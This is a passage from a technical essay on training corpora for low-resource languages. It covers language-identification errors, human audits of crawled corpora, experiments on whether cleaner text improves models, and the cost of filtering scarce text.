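|---|---|---|
| 40% (roughly English) | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% (roughly Welsh) | 8.7% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 0.9% | 49% |

The shares for English and Welsh are rough estimates from the document counts in FineWeb2. Most languages with a few gigabytes of text have shares close to that of Welsh, so good software can give them a usable corpus, but the same software would fail for a language with a tenth as much text.

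Caswell and colleagues at Google discovered the problem when they tried to build a corpus in a thousand languages. Their language-identification software had done well in ordinary tests, where the version covering 1,629 languages had a median F1 score of 97.9 out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of pages labeled as a language that are really in it) with the share of that language's pages the software finds. They then ran a version covering 224 languages on about 100 billion web pages and had people check samples in some of the smaller languages. The median precision was 5.5%. The tests were misleading because they gave every language a similar amount of text, while on the web there is millions of times more text in English than in some languages.

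### What the wrong pages are

Each language's corpus in that crawl contained a different kind of junk. Language-identification software mostly counts short sequences of letters, and some of the most common sequences in Oromo, an Ethiopian language, also occur in the English word "essay". Half of the Oromo corpus was English sentences that contained "essay" at least three times. Most of the Chechen corpus was Russian typed with a space between every letter, and the Ilocano corpus was full of garbled computer code.

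A unique script doesn't always keep other languages out of a corpus. Only Cherokee uses the Cherokee syllabary, but people on the internet borrow its characters to decorate English words, and just 16% of the Cherokee corpus was Cherokee. Divehi, the language of the Maldives, also has its own script, but people don't seem to borrow it this way, and 98.8% of its corpus was correct.

Errors between related languages are harder to eliminate. Nigerian Pidgin shares most of its vocabulary with English, so the software easily mistakes one for the other, and there is far more English than Pidgin to mislabel. The software may also lack training data for the related language or its script. Most of the Uyghur corpus was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because the software had been trained on those two languages only in Cyrillic.

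### Checking pages against a word list

One remedy is to check the words as well as the letters. Caswell and colleagues tried keeping a sentence only if at least 20% of its words appeared in a list of known words for the language. This raised precision for Oromo from 5% to 78%. The filter can't separate Pidgin from English, because English sentences contain many words that are also Pidgin. For such cases they tried a shorter list of distinctive words, such as the Pidgin "wetin", and kept any sentence with at least one of them.

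Neither list helped Swiss German, which stayed at 2%. A larger neural network, trained partly on the noisy crawl, raised Swiss German to 16% and brought the median across languages to 71.2%, but did much worse than the lists on Oromo.

Penedo and colleagues built similar lists automatically for FineWeb2. For each word, they calculated what share of its occurrences in a large multilingual collection were in a given language, and put the word on that language's list if the share was above 85%. They then counted the documents that contained no word from the list. These made up more than 10% of documents in about a third of some 1,900 languages, and the team removed them from those languages. Some lists were too short, so they kept a document without a listed word if its web address pointed to the language, for example by containing "pidgin" or ".ng".

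Native speakers then labelled 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

| Language | In the right language before | In the right language after | Correct documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.45% | 94.90% | 97.77% |
| Gilaki (spoken in Iran) | 2.10% | 27.21% | 95.24% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.75% | 4.14% | 88.57% |

The filter kept nearly all the good documents, which matters when there are so few. Only 42 of the 2,000 Gilaki documents were really Gilaki, and it kept 40 of them. But it also kept about 107 others, so most of the Gilaki corpus was still not Gilaki. Penedo and colleagues say the Moroccan Arabic corpus hardly improved because the software learned to recognise the language from text that doesn't represent it well. They could have required more matching words, at the risk of losing good documents.

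These results cast doubt on the published sizes of small corpora. FineWeb2 lists 7.74 GB of Moroccan Arabic, but if the audit applies to the released text, only about 0.3 GB is in that language. FineWeb2 also lists 3.41 GB of Middle High German, a language that died out around 1500. That is over 500 million words, probably far more than survives. The documents average about 6,000 words, so much of the text may be digitised books in later German.

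### An audit of 205 corpora

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) is the widest check by human readers. Its 51 volunteers, who between them spoke about 70 languages, read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 corpora in five public datasets. OSCAR and mC4 contain ordinary web text. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix contain sentences paired with supposed translations, so a line in these could also fail because the translation was wrong.

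| Dataset | Languages checked | Usable lines, every language counted equally | Usable lines, weighted by size | Languages with under half usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 51 | 87.2% | 98.7% | 11 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76.1% | 83.0% | 4 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72.4% | 92.7% | 9 |
| CCAligned | 65 | 29.3% | 53.5% | 44 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 23.7% | 50.6% | 19 |

Fifteen of the corpora didn't contain a single usable line. The two columns of percentages show why so few people had noticed. Anyone who draws lines at random from the whole of mC4 will mostly get English, Russian, Spanish and other large languages, which are nearly perfect. The smaller ones look much worse. Much of the Shona text, supposedly from Zimbabwe, was Kinyarwanda, and much of the Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana. (Maltese has had similar trouble, with most of one crawled sample in another language.)

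Larger corpora tended to be cleaner in all five datasets. The rank correlation between size and the usable share, which would be 1 if every larger corpus were cleaner, ranged from 0.37 in OSCAR to 0.66 in mC4. Among corpora of 10,000 to a million sentences, though, Kreutzer and colleagues found no clear pattern. A corpus of a few gigabytes is larger, with perhaps ten million sentences or more, so the worst results probably come from corpora well below the size Ciosici and Derczynski had in mind. Only 5% of the lines checked in CCAligned's Javanese corpus were usable, even though it had over a million sentence pairs.

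The averages are rough because the volunteers deliberately included the smallest languages in each dataset, and only one person read each line. They were also told to be forgiving and counted menu entries and single words as usable, so the true quality is probably lower than the table shows.

The volunteers also flagged offensive and pornographic lines, but small languages weren't consistently worse. In mC4, 0.36% of lines were pornographic when every language counted equally and 0.08% when languages were weighted by size, which suggests more pornography in the smaller languages. OSCAR showed the opposite pattern, with 0.48% and 1.63%. Offensive lines made up less than 0.2% of both datasets on either measure, which is only a handful of lines. CCAligned was the exception, with more than 10% pornography in 11 languages. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence of extra noise in small-language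 crawls than of extra abuse, for which the evidence is weak.

Problems this large are easy to find. On a sample of CCAligned, volunteers who didn't know the language but used dictionaries and web searches agreed with speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was usable. A native speaker could read 100 lines of good English in under two minutes.

### Whether the software has improved

Language identification is still unreliable on web text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used programs on 373,230 lines from web pages in 109 languages, labeled by native speakers. GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb2, had an average F1 score of 68.6 on these lines for the languages it covers. It scored 96.5 on FLORES+, a standard test made of professional translations, and 93.0 on Bible translations. CLD2, an old Google program, had the best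 score on the web lines, 79.3, but covered only 68 of the languages.

The tests don't all cover the same languages, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the older tests clearly overstate the software's accuracy. Professional translations have none of the menus, slang and broken sentences of a web page. For most small languages, the software was trained on religious text because little else was available, so a test on Bible translations uses the same kind of text. Even the new test may overstate the accuracy of some programs, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing software to find pages for people to label, and pages that no program recognises never reached the annotators.

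They also measured false positive rates on all their test sets together. GlotLID's rate averaged 0.1% across 76 languages that most of the programs support, the same as the worse rate in the example above, and 0.006% across 1,351 languages. At the lower rate, the formula gives a precision of about 61% for a language with Welsh's share of the web and 14% for one a tenth as common. These averages don't show how often the software mistakes English, or a large related language, for the one a developer wants, which the developer needs to know.

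OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose language model from 2025, nearly matched GlotLID on the 76 common languages (an F1 score of 91.8 against 93.5) but fell well behind on the 1,351 languages (70.3 against 90.0). Newer models may do better, but running one over billions of pages would cost far more than running a small classifier.

A developer can also combine two programs and keep a page only when both give it the same label. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenLID-v3* with GlotLID and their own program, also called OpenLID-v3. Their program covers 194 languages and has an extra label for text that isn't in any language. The previous version had no such label, so it labeled many garbled pages as Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. It also had no label for Serbian in the Latin alphabet, so about half of the text labeled Bosnian in the HPLT 3.0 corpus was Serbian.

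Requiring the two programs to agree gave the lowest false positive rates on all three general tests, but it also discarded good text. On three regional languages of northern Italy, precision rose from 97.6% with GlotLID alone to 98.5%, while the share of text found fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. The combination discarded 45% of the Venetian text. On posts by Twitter users writing in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the two programs never agreed, so this rule would have discarded every post.

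Kreutzer and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they ran a stronger language identifier over the worst parts of CCAligned. Median precision rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filter lost 77.5% of the good text. A stricter rule lowers f in the formula, which helps precision, but it also lowers r, which is a problem for small languages because they have little text to begin with.

### Danish and Norwegian

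Closely related languages, such as Danish and Norwegian Bokmål, are hard to separate. Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian, developed from the Danish that educated Norwegians used to write, and many sentences are identical in both. For example, "Jeg kan ikke komme i dag" means "I can't come today" in either language, so no software could identify which it is without more context. Longer texts usually contain small spelling differences that distinguish them, such as "bog" in Danish and "bok" in Bokmål for "book".

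Fedorova and colleagues tested OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID on FLORES+, where over 99% of the sentences that either program labelled Danish were Danish. On SLIDE, a harder collection with many Norwegian sentences, the figure was about 82% for OpenLID-v3 and 80% for GlotLID. Requiring the two programs to agree raised it to 89%. For Swedish, whose spelling is more distinctive, it was about 96% with either program alone. Many of the remaining errors in Scandinavian text came from names, foreign words and dates, which are common on web pages and look the same in several languages.

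The Danish Gigaword Corpus gives this confusion between Danish and Bokmål as one reason for avoiding Common Crawl. The damage depends on how much text each language has. FineWeb2 contains 45.4 million documents in Danish and 38.1 million in Bokmål. If software labelled 1% of the Bokmål documents as Danish, it would add 381,000 documents to the Danish corpus, or less than 1% of the total.

The corpus for Nynorsk, the other written form of Norwegian, has only 1.2 million documents, or 2.68 GB. If the software labelled the same 381,000 Bokmål documents as Nynorsk, they would make up nearly a quarter of the Nynorsk corpus. This mistake is also more likely. Fedorova and colleagues found that the programs confused Bokmål and Nynorsk more than any other Scandinavian pair. For some pages, either label is correct. When a native speaker relabelled a set of supposedly Nynorsk samples from the web, 40%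 were also valid Bokmål.

Luxembourgish has a similar problem with German. In *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked four collections that pair English sentences with Luxembourgish ones. The supposedly Luxembourgish side was in another language in 0.8% of pairs in WikiMatrix, 21.4% in NLLB, 70.1% in KDE4 and 99.4% in CCMatrix. WikiMatrix probably does well here because Wikipedia already has a separate edition for each language. Its poor score in the earlier audit came mostly from sentences that didn't match their translations.

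### When the language is right

A page in the right language can still be poor training text. The smallest FineWeb2 corpora are mostly Bible and Wikipedia text, with far more from the Bible, partly because religious organisations have translated it into so many languages. The language identifier, GlotLID, also contributes to the imbalance. It was trained on Bible text for many small languages, so it recognises religious text more readily than a recipe or a football report, and a crawl can therefore overrepresent religious writing.

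This problem is smaller at a few gigabytes. Only 203 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs had at least 10,000 documents, but Welsh had 832,000 and Basque 1.57 million. At that size, machine-generated text may be a greater worry.

Suppose a company machine-translates its 20,000-page website into every language it can. The translated pages would make up about 2.4% of the Welsh documents in FineWeb2, but only 0.003% of the Russian ones. The Welsh translations would probably also be worse, because translation software has less Welsh text to learn from.

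It is unclear how much of a typical small corpus is machine-generated. Kreutzer and colleagues didn't try to estimate this, and they had no category for text that was in the right language but unnatural, so they counted clumsy machine translations as usable. They thought such text might still be worth training on, but warned that it could teach a model linguistic errors and make the translation software's stock patterns look more common in the language than they are.

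Language identification won't remove machine-translated text. Fedorova and colleagues re-examined five web documents that annotators had marked as not Bokmål. Three were in Bokmål, but with so many grammatical mistakes that a non-native speaker might have written them, and both OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID still labelled them Bokmål. A machine translation with similar mistakes would presumably get the same label.

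Pages written by AI raise the same concern. Philippy and colleagues tried having a language model write instructions in Luxembourgish for existing Luxembourgish texts. The instructions were often awkward or imprecise, and the researchers got better results when the model wrote them in English, French or German. Luxembourgish is an official language with its own news sites and close ties to German, so models may well write worse in languages without those advantages. Models are also improving quickly, which could make new AI-written pages more fluent and harder to spot.

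Even Wikipedia, often the cleanest source in a small language, can contain text in other languages. An early stage of FineWeb2 labelled 2 TB of text as Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million speakers, but most of it was English and German. Penedo and colleagues had expected to remove such pages by requiring at least two common Dagbani words in every document, but they took their word list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, and it included English words. Editors of small Wikipedias often copy articles from the English edition to translate later. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the same filter removed over 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

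Developers also use Wikipedia to train language identification software, so English text left in a small edition such as Dagbani's can cause the software to label English as Dagbani. Errors on one website can then affect the labels on every page the software processes.

Articles by people who don't speak the language are harder to filter out. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large share of the Scots Wikipedia, mostly by respelling English and looking up words in a dictionary. A word list wouldn't have caught these articles, because they contained many real Scots words.

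## Whether cleaner text makes a better model at this size

Crawled text in small languages contains a lot of noise, but on most of the tests researchers have run, the noise hardly makes the model worse. Models trained on two gigabytes of messy Basque text classified documents and answered questions about as well as a model trained on the same amount of clean Basque text. But those models never had to write anything, and there is some sign that cleaner text helps more with writing.

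### The Basque comparison

Artetxe and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They wrote software to extract text from 33 specific Basque websites with Creative Commons licences. The corpus, EusCrawl, has 423 million tokens, almost the same number as the Basque part of CC100. Newspapers and local media supply about 80% of it, and Wikipedia 15%.

Native speakers judged 100 documents each from EusCrawl, CC100 and mC4 without knowing which corpus each document came from. They rated 66% of the EusCrawl documents as high quality, compared with less than 33% for each of the other two. Most of the problems in EusCrawl came from very short Wikipedia articles written to a template, such as a two-sentence article about a genus of lizards.

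The researchers trained one model on each corpus and another on the Basque Wikipedia alone, which is only 313 MiB. All were encoders, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as classification and aren't designed to write. The researchers then trained each model on labelled examples of five tasks. The scores below are out of 100.

| Task | EusCrawl | CC100 | mC4 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
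| Identifying a text's topic | 76.2 | 76.2 | 75.3 | 70.0 |
| Telling positive from negative opinions | 77.7 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| Telling whether a tweet is for or against vaccines | 57.4 | 63.4 | 59.1 | 53.2 |
| Finding names | 86.8 | 85.2 | 86.0 | 71.6 |
| Answering questions about a text | 34.6 | 35.8 | 35.2 | 27.4 |
| Average | 66.5 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 58.9 |

EusCrawl, the cleanest of the three large corpora, has the lowest average, but it is clearly behind only when the vaccine task is included. Scores on that task varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 3.5 to 5.2 points. Without it, the averages are effectively tied, at 68.8 for EusCrawl, 69.0 for CC100 and 69.2 for mC4. Using a larger model made more difference than changing the corpus, raising EusCrawl's average across all five tasks to 69.0.

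Artetxe and colleagues concluded that the size of a corpus and its range of subjects matter more than its quality. The evidence about size is weak. mC4 has 2.4 times as many tokens as CC100 and did no better. Wikipedia did much worse, but it is both small and narrow, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

Repetition may also have hurt the Wikipedia model. Every model trained for the same number of steps, up to 131 billion tokens. That is about 310 passes over EusCrawl and almost 2,000 over Wikipedia.

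The evidence about subject range is a little better. The model trained on EusCrawl did worse than those trained on the two crawls in the tests on opinions and vaccines, which both use tweets. A corpus of mostly news contains little writing like tweets, while a general crawl probably contains more.

### Four crawls in eleven languages

*Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, by Rik van Noord and colleagues, makes a similar comparison in more languages. It compares CC100, mC4 and OSCAR with MaCoCu, whose makers crawled national domains directly, such as .al for Albanian, instead of using Common Crawl. For each of 11 languages, two professional linguists graded about 200 paragraphs from every corpus that covered the language. The grades ran from "wrong language or not language" to "publishable".

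The worst result was for Maltese in mC4, where 164 of 200 paragraphs were in the wrong language. MaCoCu's Maltese text came from crawling Malta's websites directly, but half of its paragraphs weren't running text. The linguists considered only 52 of 200 usable, compared with 115 in OSCAR.

Van Noord and colleagues then continued training XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, on each corpus in Albanian, Croatian, Icelandic, Serbian and Slovenian. They tested the models on labelling parts of speech, finding names, choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, and judging whether a writer is committed to a claim. They ranked the models on each task, with 1 as the best, and gave models the same rank if their scores didn't differ significantly.

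| Corpus | Usable paragraphs (seven languages) | Publishable paragraphs (seven languages) | Average rank of models (five languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaCoCu | 84.2% | 54.3% | 2.40 |
| OSCAR | 84.1% | 59.4% | 3.05 |
| CC100 | 79.4% | 53.2% | 1.25 |
| mC4 | 63.7% | 41.3% | 2.80 |

CC100 came first, although the linguists preferred two of the other corpora. This is weak evidence that CC100's text is better, because XLM-R had already trained on it. The researchers suspect that the earlier training helped, since CC100 beat even a combination of all four corpora. They don't know why it would help, and had expected it to be a handicap, if anything, because the text was no longer new to the model.

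The other three corpora make a fairer comparison. Their ranks are close, although mC4 has about 20 percentage points fewer usable paragraphs than MaCoCu and OSCAR, and the underlying scores are often even closer. In Slovenian, XLM-R scored 88.8 at finding names before the extra training and between 89.8 and 90.7 after it, depending on the corpus. Extra training on any of the four corpora was better than no extra training, and the choice of corpus mattered less.

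Differences in size complicate this result. OSCAR was usually the smallest corpus. Its compressed Slovenian text was 0.4 GB, compared with 11 GB for mC4, so 50,000 training steps covered OSCAR's Slovenian text 96 times and mC4's about three times. To reduce the effect of this repetition, van Noord and colleagues also ranked the models after 10,000 steps. CC100 still led in that ranking, but OSCAR no longer trailed MaCoCu and mC4.

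This is only a partial control, because by then the model had still made about 19 passes over OSCAR's Slovenian text and less than one over mC4's. Training on equal-sized samples from each corpus would have been a better test. The researchers chose not to rely on such a test, reasoning that strict cleaning makes a corpus smaller and that developers have to work with the text that remains.

They also didn't train a model on Maltese, where any effect of quality should have been easiest to see. In the other languages, the linguists rejected about a third of mC4's paragraphs, but most of those were in the right language. The results therefore don't show that a model can perform well when four fifths of its corpus is in the wrong language.

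### What these tests could have missed

Noise such as website menus may do little harm to an encoder, because the encoder learns from labelled examples which features of a text matter for the task and can probably ignore whatever it learned about menus. A model that generates text may reproduce them. Both research teams say that quality might matter more for such models, though neither team measured abuse.

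Neither team varied quality alone. EusCrawl is cleaner than CC100, but it also contains more news. If cleaner text raised scores by two points and the narrower range of subjects lowered them by two, models trained on the two corpora would score about the same. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing models trained on cleaned and uncleaned copies of the same corpus.

Many tests are also too crude to detect small differences. Penedo and colleagues tried 197 tests in nine languages to find ones they could use in developing FineWeb2, and kept 84. They rejected tests if scores stayed near chance, varied too much for reasons unrelated to the corpus, or failed to rank models consistently as training went on. The Basque vaccine test might well have been rejected on these criteria, as might van Noord and colleagues' cause-and-effect test, on which most scores were between 54% and 61%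 when guessing would give 50%.

The two studies are therefore good evidence against a large effect on understanding tasks, but they can't rule out an effect of a point or two.

### Larger corpora and models that write

Cleaning clearly helps in experiments with generative models, which can write text, but these experiments mostly use far more than a few gigabytes of text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* describes models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of English or 30 billion of Norwegian. The models trained on cleaned text did considerably better than those trained on text that had only been deduplicated.

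Penedo and colleagues found that their filters improved results in all nine languages they used for development. Their finished corpus produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. The models had 1.46 billion parameters and trained on 29 or 100 billion tokens.

One of the nine languages was Swahili, of which FineWeb2 has only about 3 GB, so the Swahili result is the closest of these to the size that Ciosici and Derczynski had in mind. But 3 GB is under a billion tokens, so a training run of 29 billion tokens would repeat the finished Swahili corpus about 40 times, which few developers would do.

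Penedo and colleagues also tested single-language corpora built by other teams, often with native speakers adjusting the processing. Some of these produced better models than FineWeb2 did, which supports having someone who knows the language set the cleaning rules. The comparison was between ways of processing text, so it doesn't show that people should choose the websites by hand.

Removing all duplicates improved their models in some languages and made little difference in others. The models improved again when the team repeated certain documents up to ten times, choosing them by how many copies the crawl had originally contained. Pages with a moderate number of copies failed the quality filters less often than pages with only one copy or a very large number. Some duplication may be a sign that people found a page worth copying, although Ciosici and Derczynski count duplicated text as a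 defect.

These generative models mostly answered the same kinds of questions as the encoders, on reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense. A model can choose the right answer and still write badly, so even these experiments provide little evidence about the quality of its prose.

### Choosing text for very small corpora

The BabyLM competition has two standard corpora, one of just under 100 million words and one of 10 million. More than half of each is transcribed or scripted speech, and film subtitles alone make up 31%. Linguists would rate many of these sources poorly as publishable prose.

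*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 papers from the first competition. Most entrants had to use the standard corpus, so the results show more about how to use a small corpus than about what to put in it. Changes to the model's design brought the largest gains. Thirteen teams tried presenting the text in order of difficulty, mostly without success. Reformatting the text often helped, for example by splitting long documents into single sentences or short passages.

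One team cut the text into chunks and recombined them in 40 different ways, which worked better than 40 passes over the same arrangement. A developer with a few gigabytes could try this without discarding any text.

In *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025) built their own corpus from educational web pages, children's stories, novels, simple encyclopaedia articles and speech to children, and filtered each source for readability and content. They then trained the same model on this corpus and on the official one, at both sizes.

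| Test | Official, 10 million words | Curated, 10 million words | Official, 100 million words | Curated, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 64.96 | 67.99 | 75.68 | 74.51 |
| Supplementary grammar test | 66.8 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 57.6 |
| Keeping track of objects in a story | 40.01 | 39.46 | 34.82 | 14.65 |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 51.55 | 52.27 | 51.82 | 55.73 |
| Average, including two reading-time tests | 37.45 | 37.51 | 38.11 | 34.09 |

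Haller and colleagues conclude that quality matters more when there is little text, which is nearly the same as Ciosici and Derczynski's fourth step, but at 10 million words the curated corpus was ahead by only 0.06 points. They ran each version twice. When they later trained a similar model three times on the larger curated corpus, its average score had a standard deviation of 1.74 points, so a lead of 0.06 is too small to distinguish from chance variation between runs.

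The main grammar test gives their claim more support, since the curated corpus scored three points higher at the smaller size and one point lower at the larger. On the supplementary grammar test, however, the curated corpus scored lower at both sizes. Most of the large gap at 100 million words comes from one test, which measures keeping track of objects.

The two curated corpora also differ in content, with children's stories written by a language model making up about 10% of the smaller one and 35% of the larger. The curated corpus may have done worse at 100 million words because of the extra stories rather than because quality had stopped mattering. A proper test of the claim would keep the mixture the same and change only the size.

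Text that looks good for a small model may also be the wrong choice. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites one study in which speech to children didn't consistently help models learn grammar in English, French or German. It cites another, on German, in which complex constructions helped with grammar and fragments helped with vocabulary. If that is true of web text, a page of headings and broken sentences that a linguist would grade poorly could still be useful to a model. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* describes the multilingual track that the competition's organisers added in 2026, which lets entrants experiment with the mix of sources and languages.

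### Raw and rewritten Chichewa

In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) provide some of the little evidence on how cleaning a small corpus affects a model's writing. They continued training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to improve its Chichewa, a language of Malawi. They trained one version on unedited Chichewa pages from FineWeb2, and another on the same pages rewritten by GPT-5 to correct the grammar, improve the flow, and remove toxic passages and text in other languages. The rewritten Chichewa came to roughly 145 million tokens, well below a few gigabytes.

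They tested both versions on 11 sets of questions and on translation in each direction. The last two rows of the table show the results of adding other text to the rewritten Chichewa.

| Text used for further training | Average of 13 scores | Translation from Chichewa | Translation into Chichewa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.95 | 40.37 | 23.22 |
| Raw Chichewa | 48.77 | 47.28 | 45.11 |
| Rewritten Chichewa | 49.44 | 46.78 | 47.29 |
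| Rewritten Chichewa and English | 49.60 | 47.10 | 47.32 |
| The same, plus English text translated into Chichewa | 51.82 | 47.95 | 48.66 |

The raw pages raised the average by almost nine points, and rewriting them added only 0.67. Adding translated text raised it by another 2.2 points, so adding text, even machine-translated text, helped more than rewriting the existing pages.

Rewriting made the model slightly worse at translating out of Chichewa but more than two points better at translating into it, the only direction that required the model to write Chichewa. This is what one would expect if clean text mainly helps with writing. These scores measure overlap with a human translation in short sequences of letters and words. However, on BLEU, an older measure that counts only matching words and phrases, the gain was just 0.3 points, from 11.42 to 11.72. The scores also come without an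 estimate of how much they would vary between training runs.

The tests may also explain part of the small gain in the average. Nine of the 11 question sets were machine translations, and rewriting raised the scores on these by about one point on average. Scores fell by 1.5 and 1.2 points on the two sets that professionals had translated. A model trained on text that GPT-5 had rewritten may simply be better at reading machine-written Chichewa.

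Rewriting also changed more than the quality of the text. The instructions required GPT-5 to expand on each subject and never shorten a page, so the rewritten corpus was probably longer and may have contained facts that the original pages lacked. Zamir and colleagues made this comparison only in Chichewa. They also trained Māori models on rewritten text, but didn't test the raw text separately.

GPT-5 judged answers written by the finished Chichewa and Māori models. Those models had gone through the whole process, including training on translated text and instructions, so their success can't be credited to cleaner pages.

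### Clean text and toxic output

In the same project, a clean corpus did little to prevent toxic output. Zamir and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to remove toxic material from the text used for further training. They then trained the resulting Chichewa model to follow instructions and tested it in English. It scored 4.79 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and the Māori model scored 5.87, compared with 0.35 for Google's own instruction-trained version of Gemma 3.

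This is probably because both models started from Gemma 3's base model and not from Google's instruction-trained version. The new instruction training taught them to answer questions but evidently did less to discourage abuse. Blending the Chichewa model's parameters with those of Google's version lowered the score to 1.44. For anyone adapting a large model to a small language, the choice of starting model and the later training may therefore matter more for safety than removing the last abusive pages from the corpus.

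This comparison doesn't show that removing the toxic text was pointless, because the researchers didn't train a matching model with that text left in. They also didn't test for toxicity in Chichewa.

### Which kinds of quality matter

For classification and question answering, the most useful property of a small corpus seems to be a wide range of text in the right language. A developer should usually look for new kinds of writing rather than clean the pages already collected, if there is only time for one. Pages in the wrong language are worth removing before half-finished sentences and stray menus, because those pages take up training time and teach the model little about the target language.

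The case for correcting grammar and removing clutter is stronger for a model that will write, because readers will see any errors and clutter it learns to reproduce. The direct evidence at this size is one translation test in Chichewa. A test in which native speakers compared the output of models trained on raw and cleaned copies of the same text would be more convincing.

None of this shows that quality matters more as a corpus shrinks. The clearest benefits of cleaning come from corpora of tens of billions of tokens, while tests on small corpora found little or no benefit. Ciosici and Derczynski predicted the opposite, but the larger experiments also used generative models and better tests, so corpus size may not explain the difference.

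## What filtering costs when text is scarce

A stricter filter leaves cleaner text but less of it. Developers with trillions of tokens can discard most of them and still train without repeating text, but those with half a billion have to repeat whatever is left. A model learns less from a text each time it trains on it, so filtering too much makes a corpus less useful than it was unfiltered. In the most direct test at this size, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted English best after training on unfiltered web text.

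### How fast repeats lose their value

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to compare repeated text with fresh text. Repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to about four epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained once on 178 billion. Later epochs helped less and less, and those after about 16 helped little.

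They fitted a formula to these results:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/15))

Here U is the number of unique tokens in the corpus, E is the number of epochs, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant 15 comes from the experiments. D′ can't exceed 16U, however long training continues.

The table applies the formula to the small imaginary corpus of 500 million tokens. In every row, the model trains on 5 billion tokens, counting repeats.

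| Share of corpus kept | Unique tokens | Epochs | Equivalent fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 million | 10 | 3.9 billion tokens |
| 50% | 250 million | 20 | 2.9 billion tokens |
| 13% | 65 million | 77 | 1.0 billion tokens |
| 2.1% | 10.5 million | 476 | 0.2 billion tokens |

The formula treats every token as equally useful, so the table shows only the loss from filtering. As a rough guide, the text kept by the 13% filter would have to be almost four times as useful per token to make up for the text it removed.

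The lower rows are probably optimistic. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that too many epochs can make a model worse, which the older formula doesn't allow for. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

They also found that the limit depends on how long a model trains relative to its size. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D is the total number of training tokens, counting repeats, and N is the number of parameters. That is roughly five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. For a corpus of 500 million tokens, they predict that a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs would reach the lowest loss.

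### Five filters on 670 million tokens

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering is worthwhile. They drew random samples, or pools, from Common Crawl pages collected before 2023. The smallest pool had about 670 million tokens, within the range Ciosici and Derczynski had in mind. Mohri and colleagues made five filtered versions of this pool.

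| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass the three filters above and some similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
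| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents left after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

Mohri and colleagues wanted the best result each version could produce, however much computing it took. They trained models ranging from 15 million to a billion parameters for many different lengths of time. They also tuned weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. They scored each model by its average loss on three collections of clean English: C4, a set of educational web pages and a set of machine-written texts.

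Models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions. The billion-parameter model trained on the pool reached the lowest loss. The 15-million-parameter model did better on the versions made with the four looser filters than on the pool, and the gap showed no sign of closing even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes over the pool.

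Nearly three quarters of the pool failed the English filter, yet large models predicted English better when they trained on the whole pool. Some of the rejected text was probably misclassified English. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of that text from any benefit of text in other languages.

To check whether the strictest filter lost only because it left just 14 million tokens, Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version had. Collecting that much filtered text would take a pool of nearly 5 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the unfiltered pool in the test. The unfiltered pool still won once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough. Scores on question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

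The loosest filter tested removed half the text, so a filter that removes only the worst tenth might do better than no filter.

In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison, training an 80-million-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens in each case, counting repeats. A single pass over unfiltered text gave a better result than 32 passes over 50 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, but they think a filter of medium strictness would probably beat both.

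### Why the size of the pool matters

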